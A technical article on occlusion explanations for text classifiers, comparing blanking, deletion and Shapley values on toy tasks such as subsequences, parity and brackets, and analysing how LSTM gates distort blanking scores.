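# Occlusion explanations and destroyed context: what happens when removing one token changes the task

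## How occlusion scores a token

Occlusion explains a single output of a trained classifier. To find out why a network labelled a film review positive, a researcher removes one word from the review, runs the network again and records how much its output changed. Repeating this for every word gives each one a score, and papers usually print the text as a heatmap, with each word shaded according to its score. Occlusion is an attribution method, meaning that it scores each part of an input for its importance to the output. Some attribution methods compute derivatives of the output, or pass the output backwards through the layers of the network. Occlusion only requires running the model, so unlike the derivative methods, it needs no access to the model's parameters, as the review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) points out.

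For a text, the parts are tokens: the words or symbols of the input sequence. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be the sequence, $S_c(x)$ the model's output for class $c$, and $x_{\setminus t}$ the same sequence with token $t$ removed. The occlusion score of token $t$ is

$$R_t = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus t}).$$

A positive score means the output for class $c$ was higher with the token than without it, and a negative score means it was lower. Scoring each token requires one extra run of the model.

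The output $S_c$ can be either the logit $f_c$, which is the classifier's raw score for class $c$, or the probability $P_c = \exp(f_c) / \sum_k \exp(f_k)$, which is computed from the logits of all classes. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) defines occlusion both as a difference of logits and as a difference of probabilities. These two scores can disagree. For example, a word that raises the logits of all classes by the same amount has a positive logit score but a probability score of zero, because probabilities depend only on the gaps between the classes' logits. From here on, "occlusion score" means the difference of logits unless probability is named.

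### Three ways to remove a token

A network cannot run on a sequence with a gap in it, so removing "truly" from "a truly funny film" means either closing the gap or filling it with something else.

Blanking replaces the vector for "truly" with zeros but keeps its position, so the network still processes four vectors. Deletion removes the word and closes the gap, leaving the three words "a funny film". Substitution puts another word in the slot, as in "a mildly funny film".

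Usage varies, but many papers call blanking "occlusion" and deletion "omission". Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, cover both with one formula, which removes a stretch of the sequence and joins the remaining parts either directly or with all-zero vectors in between. The stretch can be longer than one word. With two-word stretches, the score of "truly" is the average of the effects of removing "a truly" and removing "truly funny".

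The choice of operation is part of the score's definition, and work on images shows how much it can affect the result. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered the same picture with grey patches of several sizes and got visibly different heatmaps. The main subject stood out only with the larger patches. The fill can vary too. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixels instead of plain grey, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a proposal to fill the area with plausible content from a generative model, since a grey patch can leave artefacts. Both are forms of substitution, in the terms used above.

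### From image patches to words

The occlusion method began with images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier had located the object in a photograph or was relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in the network's top convolutional layer, but the class output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore does not guarantee a large occlusion score.

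Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to words. They trained three recurrent networks on film-review sentences (a plain one, an LSTM and an LSTM that runs in both directions) and erased words one at a time. Their score is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over the test sentences that contain the word, which differs from both of the differences above. On this measure "greatest" scored 9.5 in the two-directional LSTM, 5.6 in the ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in the plain network. Some scores were negative. In the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", erasing "skip" made the correct label more probable, for a score of −0.83. The scale is lopsided because erasing a word can at best reduce the loss to zero, a relative change of −1, while the loss can rise without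 limit; "masterpiece" scored 104. These scores therefore can't be compared directly with logit differences.

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) introduced the omission score in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. It measures how much deleting a word changes the direction of the network's representation of the sentence. To score "black" in "the black dog is running", they ran the network on that sentence and on "the dog is running", and took one minus the cosine between the two final internal states. The score isn't tied to a class and can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a word supports or counts against an answer.

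### Where the score is exact

There is one kind of classifier on which occlusion works perfectly. Suppose the logit is a constant plus a fixed weight for each word, regardless of order:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} w(x_t).$$

Blanking or deleting token $t$ removes its weight from the sum and changes nothing else, so $R_t = w(x_t)$. The scores sum to $\sum_t R_t = f(x) - b$, where $f(x)$ is the logit and $b$ is the constant the model would output for an empty text.

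In an invented example, $b = 0.3$ and the weights are 0 for "a", 0.4 for "truly", 1.9 for "funny" and −0.1 for "film". The logit for "positive" is then 2.5. If the logit for "negative" stays at zero, the probability of "positive" is 0.924.

| Word removed | Logit without it | Logit score | Probability without it | Probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.924 | 0.000 |
| truly | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.891 | 0.033 |
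| funny | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.646 | 0.278 |
| film | 2.6 | −0.1 | 0.931 | −0.007 |

The logit scores equal the weights and sum to 2.2, which is 2.5 minus the constant. The probability scores sum to about 0.305, but the probability rises by 0.350 from the empty text to the full sentence. Even in this example, the scores add up to the total change only for logits, because the conversion to probabilities is nonlinear. Replacing a word instead of removing it also changes its score. If "dull", with an invented weight of −1.7, replaces "funny", then "funny" scores 3.6, which is its own weight minus the weight of "dull".

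Ancona and colleagues use a linear example to show how occlusion differs from derivatives. A model forecasts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, whatever the sums invested. Occlusion scores depend on the sums. With 1,000 in the first investment and 50 in the second (amounts chosen for illustration), the scores are 1,050 and 500, which add up to the forecast. Ancona and colleagues also show that, in general, a feature's occlusion score equals its value times the average derivative of the output as that feature moves from zero to its actual value and the other features stay at theirs. The values of the other features make no difference in the linear model, because its derivatives are constant.

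### Removal and contribution

People use occlusion scores to answer two questions. The first, about removal, is whether the output would change without the token, and by how much. The second, about contribution, is how much of the model's actual output is due to the token.

The occlusion score answers the removal question by definition, for whichever removal operation produced it. The contribution question asks for something else, a division of the output among the tokens. Methods built for that purpose impose the division as a condition. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, writes it as

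$$f_c(x) = R_{\text{bias}} + \sum_t R_t,$$

so that the scores, together with a remainder for the network's constants, add up to the logit. The condition is what lets Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, interpret the scores of one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, as the share that each input contributed. Nothing in the definition of occlusion imposes it. When Arras, Osman and colleagues tabulate the quantity that each method distributes over the inputs, the entry for occlusion is a dash.

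The review of attribution methods in computer vision distinguishes perturbing the input, which explains how predictions change, from gradient-based methods, which quantify what features contribute. Poerner and colleagues do not make this distinction. They take a higher score for one word than for another to mean that the word contributed more to the decision, and they apply this reading to every method they test, including blanking and deletion.

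With an additive classifier, it is safe to read a token's removal effect as its share of the logit. The logit is a sum with one term per token, and each term depends on that token alone. The term for "funny" is 1.9, so removing "funny" lowers the logit by 1.9. Requiring the scores to add up to the logit would not be enough to guarantee this match, since 2.2 can be split among four words in any number of ways. Shapley values, a scheme from game theory that *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* treats as occlusion over a much broader set of patterns, would give the same four scores.

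### Recurrent classifiers

Few networks for text have this additive form. A recurrent classifier reads the tokens in order and keeps a state, which is a list of numbers. At step $t$ it computes a new state from the old state and the vector $x_t$ of the current token. After the last token, a final layer turns the state into logits, so the classifier can use information about the first word only if the state still contains it at the end.

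The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a more elaborate state. It has a memory $c_t$, usually called the cell state, and a part of that memory on show, the hidden state $h_t$. In the standard version, its update consists of six equations:

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
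$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the constants $b$ are the network's parameters. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The letter $f$ with a time index is a gate, and has nothing to do with the logit $f_c$.)

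The candidate $g_t$ is what the network could write into memory at this step. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate goes in. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, where 1 keeps an entry whole and 0 erases it. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state, which the next step and the final layer use.

The additive classifier is a special case of this network. If the input and forget gates stay at 1, the memory sums the candidates. If each candidate also depends only on the current token, the memory is a sum with one term per token, up to the last $\tanh$. Otherwise, what the network does with a token can depend on every token before it, because the gates and the candidate are computed from $h_{t-1}$ as well as $x_t$.

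### Three tasks with known answers

Occlusion is easier to evaluate on tasks so simple that anyone can say which tokens matter. Hao defines three such tasks, all on strings of symbols, and solves them with LSTMs whose weights were set by hand. Each symbol enters the network as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so occluding a symbol means changing that 1 to a 0.

The counting task is to label a string of a's and b's *True* if it has more a's than b's, and *False* otherwise. For example, `aaab` is *True*, while `ab` and `bbbba` are *False*. Hao thinks a good explanation gives all symbols scores of roughly equal size, with opposite signs for a's and b's.

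The subsequence task takes strings of a's, b's, c's and d's. The answer is *True* if the string contains at least one of the subsequences `ab`, `bc`, `cd` or `dc`. The two letters must appear in that order, but other letters may come between them, so `acb` is *True* because its a comes before its b. The string `aaa` is *False*. A symbol should have a nonzero score exactly when it is part of one of the four subsequences.

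In the bracket task, the input is the beginning of a correctly nested string of round and square brackets, and the answer is the bracket that closes the last one still open. After `[([]` the answer is `)`, and after `(()[` it is `]`. If every bracket is already closed, as in `[()]`, the answer is *None*. Hao expects the last unclosed bracket to get the score with the largest magnitude.

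## When the remaining tokens pose a different question

An occlusion score can look odd because the network handles the altered input badly or because the altered input has a different correct answer. To isolate the second cause, this section assumes a perfect classifier, which outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no and is right about every string that has a correct answer. Symbols are removed only by deletion, so the classifier always receives an ordinary string, one symbol shorter than the original. Any oddity in the scores must then come from the task. Figures below without a cited source are calculated directly from the rules of the task.

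### Letters that need each other

In the subsequence task, the answer for `acb` is yes. Deleting the `a` leaves `cb` and deleting the `b` leaves `ac`, and the answer for both is no. Deleting the `c` leaves `ab`, for which the answer is still yes. So `a` and `b` score 1 each and `c` scores 0. These scores pick out the right letters, but they sum to 2 when the output is only 1, because deletion gives `a` and `b` each full credit for a yes that they produce together.

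The string `aab` has the opposite problem. Its scores are 0, 0 and 1, which add up correctly to 1 but miss two of the letters that matter. Deleting either a changes nothing because the other a remains. Hao gives the same reason for the zeros that one of his hand-built networks produced for the two a's of `aacb`. A heatmap of the scores for `aab` would suggest that the b alone produced the answer, but the answer is no for a b with no a before it. In `aabb`, no single deletion changes the answer, so all four letters score 0.

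*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this failure with a person who knows Boolean logic and is asked for the value of "1 OR 1". The person answers 1, and hiding either value alone doesn't change the answer. Testing one value at a time therefore wrongly suggests that both values are irrelevant.

Papers disagree about what scores redundant tokens should get. Hao's standard for the subsequence task credits both a's in `aab`. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) applies a similar standard to images with two patches, either of which is enough for the model's exact output, and treats crediting both as desirable. It cautions that some methods credit both only because they credit nearly everything, including a patch with no effect. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tests explanations on logic gates and has a weaker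 standard. When an OR is true, an explanation needs to credit only one true input. Deletion fails both standards because it credits neither a.

### Parity

The parity task asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The string `1011` has three, so the output is 1. Deleting any one of them leaves two and the output falls to 0, so every 1 scores +1. Deleting the 0 doesn't change the output, so it scores 0.

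Adding a 1 at the end gives `10111`, which has four 1s and an output of 0. Deleting any 1 leaves three and raises the output to 1, so every 1 scores −1. The three original 1s are in the same places and each still switches the running count between odd and even, but the added token has changed the sign of their scores.

In the additive classifier, a negative score means that a token counts against the class wherever it appears. In the parity task, however, the sign only reflects whether the full string was odd or even. It doesn't show whether a 1 favours "odd" in general, because that depends on the rest of the string.

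### Brackets

In the bracket task, the correct answer for `[([]` is `)`. Let the output be 1 if the correct answer is `)` and 0 otherwise.

| Symbol deleted | String left | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, `[` | `( [ ]` | `)` | 0 |
| 2nd, `(` | `[ [ ]` | `]` | 1 |
| 3rd, `[` | `[ ( ]` | no correct answer | undefined |
| 4th, `]` | `[ ( [` | `]` | 1 |

The open round bracket should score highest, but it ties with the fourth symbol, which belongs to a pair that is already closed. Deleting the fourth symbol leaves the third unclosed, making it the last open bracket. Deleting the third symbol leaves a closing square bracket paired with an open round one. No continuation can make that string correctly nested, so even a perfect classifier could not answer correctly.

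Deleting the closed pair as a unit leaves `[(`, where the correct next bracket is still `)`. The pair as a whole doesn't affect the answer, even though one of its brackets scores as highly as the bracket that determines the answer.

### Interaction terms

All these scores follow from one piece of algebra. Let $N$ be the set of all tokens in the string. For any group of tokens $G$, let $v(G)$ be the output when the string is reduced to the tokens in $G$, in their original order. The deletion score of token $t$ is then $R_t = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{t\})$.

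The interaction term $I(G)$ is the part of $v(G)$ that the smaller groups inside $G$ do not account for:

$$I(G) = v(G) - \sum_{H \subsetneq G} I(H).$$

The calculation starts with the empty group, whose term is the output on an empty string, then moves up through single tokens, pairs and larger groups. Štrumbelj and Kononenko build their explanations from such terms, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends, and show that each term always exists and is unique.

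*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a language example, the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that effect from the output. Ren and colleagues prove that the terms reproduce a network's output on every masked version of the input. That result alone is weak evidence about how a network works, because an input of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ masked versions and $2^n$ terms, enough to match any function exactly. Their experiments are more informative. For most of the networks they examined, between 10 and 100 terms were enough for a good approximation.

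Rearranging the definition shows that the output on the full string is the sum of all the terms. Deleting token $t$ removes every term whose group includes $t$ and leaves the others as they were, so

$$R_t = \sum_{G \ni t} I(G).$$

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove this for occlusion with a fixed replacement value. Their argument uses only the outputs on the reduced inputs, so it also holds for deletion. Occlusion is exact for the additive classifier because every term beyond the single tokens is zero. In non-additive classifiers, as Deng and colleagues point out, occlusion allocates the same interaction term to each token in it.

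For `aab`, call the letters $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$. The output is 1 for any group that contains b and at least one a, and 0 for every other group. All the single-letter terms are therefore zero, and so is the term for the two a's. The remaining terms are

$$I(a_1, b) = 1, \qquad I(a_2, b) = 1, \qquad I(a_1, a_2, b) = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1.$$

The negative term corrects for redundancy. Each a makes a subsequence with the b, but the output can't rise above 1, so the full group has to take back the surplus. The deletion scores follow:

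$$R_{a_1} = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad R_{a_2} = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad R_b = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1.$$

A zero score can therefore mean that a token appears in no terms, as with the c in `acb`, or that its terms cancel, as with the a's in `aab`.

The same algebra explains the sums. A term for a group of $k$ tokens enters $k$ different scores, so

$$\sum_t R_t = \sum_G |G|\, I(G).$$

For `acb`, only the term for the pair a and b is nonzero, and the sum is 2. For `aab`, the sum is $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$, which equals the output only by coincidence.

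In the parity task, every group of 1s has a term whose magnitude doubles with each added 1. The term is 1 for a single 1, −2 for a pair, 4 for a group of three and −8 for a group of four. Each 1 in `1011` has its own single term and belongs to two pairs and one group of three, so its terms sum to $1 - 4 + 4 = 1$. Each 1 in `10111` has its own single term and belongs to three pairs, three groups of three and one group of four, so its terms sum to $1 - 6 + 12 - 8 = -1$. The sign flips because the extra 1 adds several large terms.

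Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe occlusion as ignoring interactions, and warn that it may give scores near zero to a group of correlated features that are important together. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' result that occlusion includes every interaction in full, although the two seem opposed. Occlusion measures each token's effect only with all the other tokens present. That measurement includes all the interactions, but only as a total, which hides terms that cancel.

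### Sharing the terms equally

Shapley values use the same terms but divide each one equally among its members:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{G \ni t} \frac{I(G)}{|G|}.$$

In `aab`, each `a` gets half of its pair term and a third of the negative term, so its value is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{6}$. The `b` gets half of each pair term and a third of the negative term, so its value is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$. The three values add up to 1.

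An equivalent way to calculate these values is to start with an empty string and add the tokens in a random order, keeping each in its original position relative to the others. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that token is added, taken across all orders. The letters of `aab` can be added in six orders. In four of them, the b is added after at least one a and changes the answer to yes. In the other two, the b is added first and the next a changes the answer to yes, so each a does this in one order.

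| String | Output | Deletion scores | Sum of deletion scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `acb` | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| `aab` | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| `aabb` | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| `1011` | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 |
| `10111` | 0 | −1, 0, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Equal sharing ends the repeated counting because the Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output on the full string and the output on the empty one. Covert and colleagues call this property efficiency, and it is part of the reason they consider the Shapley value the most complete of the ways of summarising removals that they compare.

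Deng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that recognises a study room from the objects in it. The model outputs 3 if a book is present and adds 2 if a desk and a lamp are there too, so its output for all three is 5. Occlusion gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp, a total of 9. Shapley values give $3\frac{2}{3}$ to the book and $\frac{2}{3}$ to each of the others, a total of 5. Occlusion violates one of the principles that Deng and colleagues propose for a faithful attribution, that the shares of an interaction must add up to the interaction.

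Sharing also gives redundant tokens some credit. For "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over the possible values of anything hidden, so the result is 1 with probability 3/4 when both values are hidden. Revealing either value raises the probability by 1/4, to 1, and then revealing the other adds nothing. Each value alone therefore has a term of 1/4, and the pair has a term of −1/4. Sharing the pair's term equally leaves each value with 1/8, and together they account for the rise from 3/4 to 1.

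The last row of the table shows a problem that sharing does not fix. Every token in `10111` has a Shapley value of 0, so the values do not distinguish the four 1s from the 0, whose deletion never changes the output. A 1 raises the output if it is added first or third among the 1s, and lowers it by the same amount if it is added second or fourth. These positions are equally likely, so the effects cancel. Explaining "even" instead of "odd" would not help. The empty string is also even, so there is no difference between the two outputs to divide among the tokens.

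A method can thus divide the output exactly and still fail to identify the tokens the answer depends on. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* takes a different approach to XOR, the two-input version of parity. Even when the output is 0, its standard counts a pair of true inputs as relevant, or all the inputs if they are all false.

Shapley values also take far more computation than deletion. For a text of 20 tokens, deletion requires the model's output for 20 shortened strings. Without shortcuts, Shapley values require the output for all $2^{20}$ groups of tokens, which is just over a million. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid this by estimating the values from a random sample of token orders.

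### Broken strings

Many of these extra strings are stranger than any that a single deletion produces. The bracket string `[([]` has 16 subsets of symbols, counting the empty one and the full string. Three of them, `]`, `(]` and `[(]`, break the nesting rules. The task defines no answer for these three, but the Shapley formula requires a number for each, so whoever applies it has to choose a convention.

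One convention is to give every broken string an output of 0. Another is to ignore a closing bracket that doesn't match, so that `(]` and `[(]` still call for `)` and have an output of 1, while `]` alone has an output of 0. Both are reasonable, and both agree with the rules of the task wherever the rules apply. They give different explanations:

| Symbol of `[([]` | Broken strings count as 0 | Unmatched closing brackets are ignored |
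|---|---|---|
| 1st, `[` | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd, `(` | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3rd, `[` | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| 4th, `]` | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Both conventions improve on deletion by giving the open round bracket the largest value. But the third symbol counts in favour of the answer under one convention and against it under the other. With a trained network, nobody deliberately chooses the convention. The network gives some output for the string `(]`, and that output is included in the average just like the outputs on proper strings.

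### A changed question and an unfamiliar input

The bracket example mixes two distinct problems. Deleting a token can change the question, leaving a proper input whose correct answer differs from the original one. It can also leave an input unlike anything the model learned to handle, and the model's output may then be weak evidence of how it treats normal inputs.

The subsequence and parity tasks have only the first problem. Every string of a's, b's, c's and d's has a correct answer in the subsequence task, and every string of 0s and 1s has one in the parity task. A network could train on all the strings that deletion produces, get every one of them right, and still give `aab` the scores 0, 0 and 1. Hao notes that removing a symbol from a subsequence string always leaves a valid string, unlike removing a word in ordinary language tasks. (Blanking does not share this advantage, because a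 zero vector stands for no letter at all.)

In the bracket task, deleting the second or the fourth symbol changes the question, while deleting the third produces an input with no answer. The task doesn't define a correct output for broken strings, so more training can make a network's behaviour on them more predictable but not correct.

Two invented film reviews show the same difference in English. Deleting "not" from "not a funny film" leaves "a funny film", an ordinary phrase with the opposite sentiment. Deleting "film" from "a truly funny film" leaves "a truly funny", an odd fragment with much the same sentiment. A perfect classifier would produce a large score in the first case. In the second, a large score would suggest that the network had reacted to the broken phrase. Remedies that keep the altered input realistic address only the second case, since "a funny film" is already realistic.

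### What if the token were absent?

The deletion score measures the effect of removing a token, and in the examples above it does so correctly whenever the shortened string is valid. Removing any one of the 1s from `10111` would leave an odd number of them, and `[([]` would call for a square bracket if its last symbol were removed. Someone who wants to know which single deletion would change a classifier's answer needs these scores. Shapley values would mislead them, because each `a` in `aab` has a positive Shapley value even though deleting either one has no effect.

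Covert and colleagues connect removal-based explanations to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge whether something mattered by imagining the situation without it. They also identify removal with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect.

The defence is weakest when a score is zero. Such tests rely on a theory of causation in which, in the philosopher David Lewis's version, one event depends causally on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened without it. Lewis noted that this dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that tests of neural networks based on it therefore systematically miss causes when several are present and each would be enough on its own. The string `aabb` is an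 extreme case, since the test finds no cause for its yes even though an empty string would not have received one. So a zero deletion score doesn't show that the token played no part in the output, although a nonzero score does show that the output depended on it.

Deleting groups of tokens can reveal some causes that single deletions miss. Removing both a's from `aab` changes the answer, so the pair scores 1 even though each a scores 0. But the number of possible groups doubles with each extra token, so it is hard to know which ones to try. A group's score also applies to the group as a whole, not to each token in it. Deng and colleagues show that when occlusion covers a patch of an image and gives every pixel in it the resulting score, a pixel can receive credit for interactions it had no part in.

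Deletion can also miss ways the output depends on a token, because removing a token is different from replacing it. The 0 in `1011` scores 0 under deletion, since removing it doesn't change the number of 1s. Substituting a 1 gives the string four 1s and reverses the answer, which shows that the output does depend on that position holding a 0.

Even a clear answer to the question may not settle how much a token contributed. Mueller retells a story by the philosopher Ned Hall to show that dependence doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would not have been in danger.

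The closed pair in `[([]` resembles the story, though Mueller does not apply it to brackets. The inner `[` would change the answer if the `]` did not close it, but removing the whole pair would leave the answer the same. Deletion therefore gives the `]` full credit for preventing a change that only the inner `[` made possible. Whether that counts as a contribution to the answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. The deletion score can't settle this, because it compares the full string with only one alternative.

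## What a recurrent network does with a blanked or deleted token

A recurrent network's answer depends on its state as well as the string left after a removal, whereas a perfect classifier's answer depends only on the string. Deletion and blanking change that state differently, so the same word can get two different scores. Unless a source is named, the derivations and numbers below follow from the update equations, with invented weights.

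### State and suffix

Let $s_t$ be the network's state after token $t$ (in an LSTM, $c_t$ and $h_t$ together), and write one step of reading as $s_t = A(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. The tokens after position $t$ are the suffix. Let $L_t(s)$ be the logit the network outputs if it reads the suffix starting from state $s$. At the last position the suffix is empty, so $L_t$ is the final layer.

In the real run, the network starts the suffix in state $A(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. After a deletion it starts in $s_{t-1}$, the state from before the token. After blanking it starts in $A(s_{t-1}, 0)$, which is the earlier state after one update on a zero vector. The two scores are therefore

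$$R_t^{\text{del}} = L_t(A(s_{t-1}, x_t)) - L_t(s_{t-1}),$$
$$R_t^{\text{blank}} = L_t(A(s_{t-1}, x_t)) - L_t(A(s_{t-1}, 0)).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R_t^{\text{del}} - R_t^{\text{blank}} = L_t(A(s_{t-1}, 0)) - L_t(s_{t-1}).$$

The token $x_t$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gap between the scores is the same whichever word stood there. The gap is the effect of inserting a blank at that point in the text. In "a truly funny film", the gap for "truly" would not change if the word were "mildly".

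### When blanking equals deletion

The scores agree for every possible suffix if a step on the zero vector leaves the state as it was. A zero vector removes only the terms $W x_t$ from the LSTM's equations. The gates and the candidate still receive the recurrent terms and the constants:

$$f^\circ = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \quad i^\circ = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \quad g^\circ = \tanh(U_g h_{t-1} + b_g).$$

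The memory after the blank is $f^\circ \odot c_{t-1} + i^\circ \odot g^\circ$, which equals the old memory exactly when

$$(1 - f^\circ) \odot c_{t-1} = i^\circ \odot g^\circ.$$

A blank leaves the memory unchanged if $f^\circ = 1$ and $i^\circ \odot g^\circ = 0$, because it then erases nothing and adds nothing. Otherwise it must write back exactly what it erases, which it cannot do in general. The hidden state depends on the output gate as well as the memory, so two prefixes can leave the same $h_{t-1}$ with different memories. The blank then writes the same values for both prefixes, but what it erases differs unless $f^\circ$ is 1.

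For a blank to have no effect, it must also leave the hidden state unchanged. If the blank preserves the memory, the new hidden state is $\sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})$, so the output gate must have the same values as it did one step earlier. Otherwise the next token's gates receive a different hidden state, or the final layer does if the blank is the last token.

Hao's hand-built network for the counting task comes very close to meeting the condition. Its gates sit at $\sigma(50)$, which falls short of 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and its candidate depends only on the current symbol, so a zero vector writes nothing. (In another of his networks, a blank resets the state completely.)

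There is no particular reason to expect a trained LSTM to behave like this. Its recurrent terms and constants would have to hold every forget gate at 1 after any prefix, and either every candidate at 0 or every input gate shut. Training fits these parameters to the tokens in the training text, which seldom include a zero vector except as padding. Arras and colleagues explain in their chapter on LSTMs that the forget gate must be at or near 1 if early and late inputs are to get equal credit during learning. But a network can meet this condition on every real word by relying on the word's own term, $W_f x_t$, to hold the gate open, and blanking the word removes that term.

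### A forget gate with a bias of 1

Consider an LSTM with a single unit, whose forget gate has a constant of 1 (a common starting value in training) and no recurrent weight. On a blank step the gate receives nothing else, so it opens to $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$. The step keeps about 73% of the memory and loses 27%. To simplify the arithmetic, let the blank write nothing, let later steps preserve the memory and let the logit be the final memory. The scores are then

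$$R_t^{\text{blank}} = (f_t - 0.731)\,c_{t-1} + i_t g_t, \qquad R_t^{\text{del}} = (f_t - 1)\,c_{t-1} + i_t g_t.$$

Suppose the memory is 2 before token $t$, and the token adds 0.5 to it. The scores still depend on $f_t$, the forget gate's value for the real token, because the token's vector is also an input to that gate.

| Forget gate on the real token | Memory after it | Blanking score | Deletion score |
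|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.731 | 1.96 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | −0.56 | −1.10 |

In the first row, deletion recovers the 0.5 that the token wrote. Blanking gives about twice as much, and the extra 0.54 comes from earlier memory that the blank destroyed. A token that wrote nothing would still score 0.54, and one that wrote −0.3 would score +0.24, which has the wrong sign.

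In the second row, the real token erases as much memory as a blank does, so the two losses cancel and the blanking score equals the amount the token wrote. The deletion score is slightly negative because removing the token spares the older memory one round of decay, and the amount preserved is slightly more than the 0.5 the token wrote. In the third row, the token clears most of the memory, as "but" might, and both scores are negative even though the token wrote a positive amount.

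A blank can weaken the memory of every token before it, so its effect can grow along the text. Suppose 21 identical tokens each write 0.2 and keep the forget gate at 1, so the final memory is 4.2. Deletion gives every token a score of 0.2. Blanking gives the first token 0.2, the eleventh 0.74 and the last 1.28, and the scores add up to 15.5. A heatmap of the blanking scores would suggest that the network relied on the end of the text, even though it treated all the tokens alike.

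Blanking several tokens in a row compounds the loss. Two blanks keep 53% of the memory, five keep 21% and ten keep 4%. Deleting the tokens instead leaves the earlier memory intact, however many are deleted. The candidate's constant can also distort the memory. If it is 0.2 and the input gate is half open, each blank adds $0.5 \tanh(0.2) \approx 0.10$. A long run of blanks then pulls the memory towards 0.37, whatever its earlier value, because at that level each blank adds as much as it removes.

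### How later tokens are read

In a full LSTM, later steps do more than preserve the difference, because their gates and candidates depend on the hidden state. Let primes mark the run without token $t$. For each later token $k$,

$$c_k - c'_k = f_k \odot (c_{k-1} - c'_{k-1}) + (f_k - f'_k) \odot c'_{k-1} + (i_k \odot g_k - i'_k \odot g'_k).$$

The first term carries forward the difference that already existed. The second is nonzero when token $k$ erases a different share of the memory than it did in the real run, and the third is nonzero when it writes something different. If the gates and the candidate did not depend on the state, only the first term would remain.

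A made-up network with two units shows how much the third term can matter. One unit holds a negation flag $n$, which "not" sets to 1. The other holds the sentiment, and "funny" writes $\tanh(1.47(1 - 2n))$ to it, which is 0.9 without the flag and −0.9 with it. If the logit is the sentiment unit's memory, "not funny" has a logit of −0.9, and deleting "not" raises it to 0.9. So "not" scores −1.8 even though it writes nothing to the sentiment unit. The whole score comes from the change in what "funny" writes, and it equals the interaction term for the pair.

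Blanking a token can affect later words in the same way. If "a" comes between the two words and leaves both units unchanged, deleting it has no effect, so it scores 0. But if blanking it keeps only 73% of the flag, "funny" writes −0.59 instead of −0.9, and "a" scores −0.31 because the blank weakened the effect of "not".

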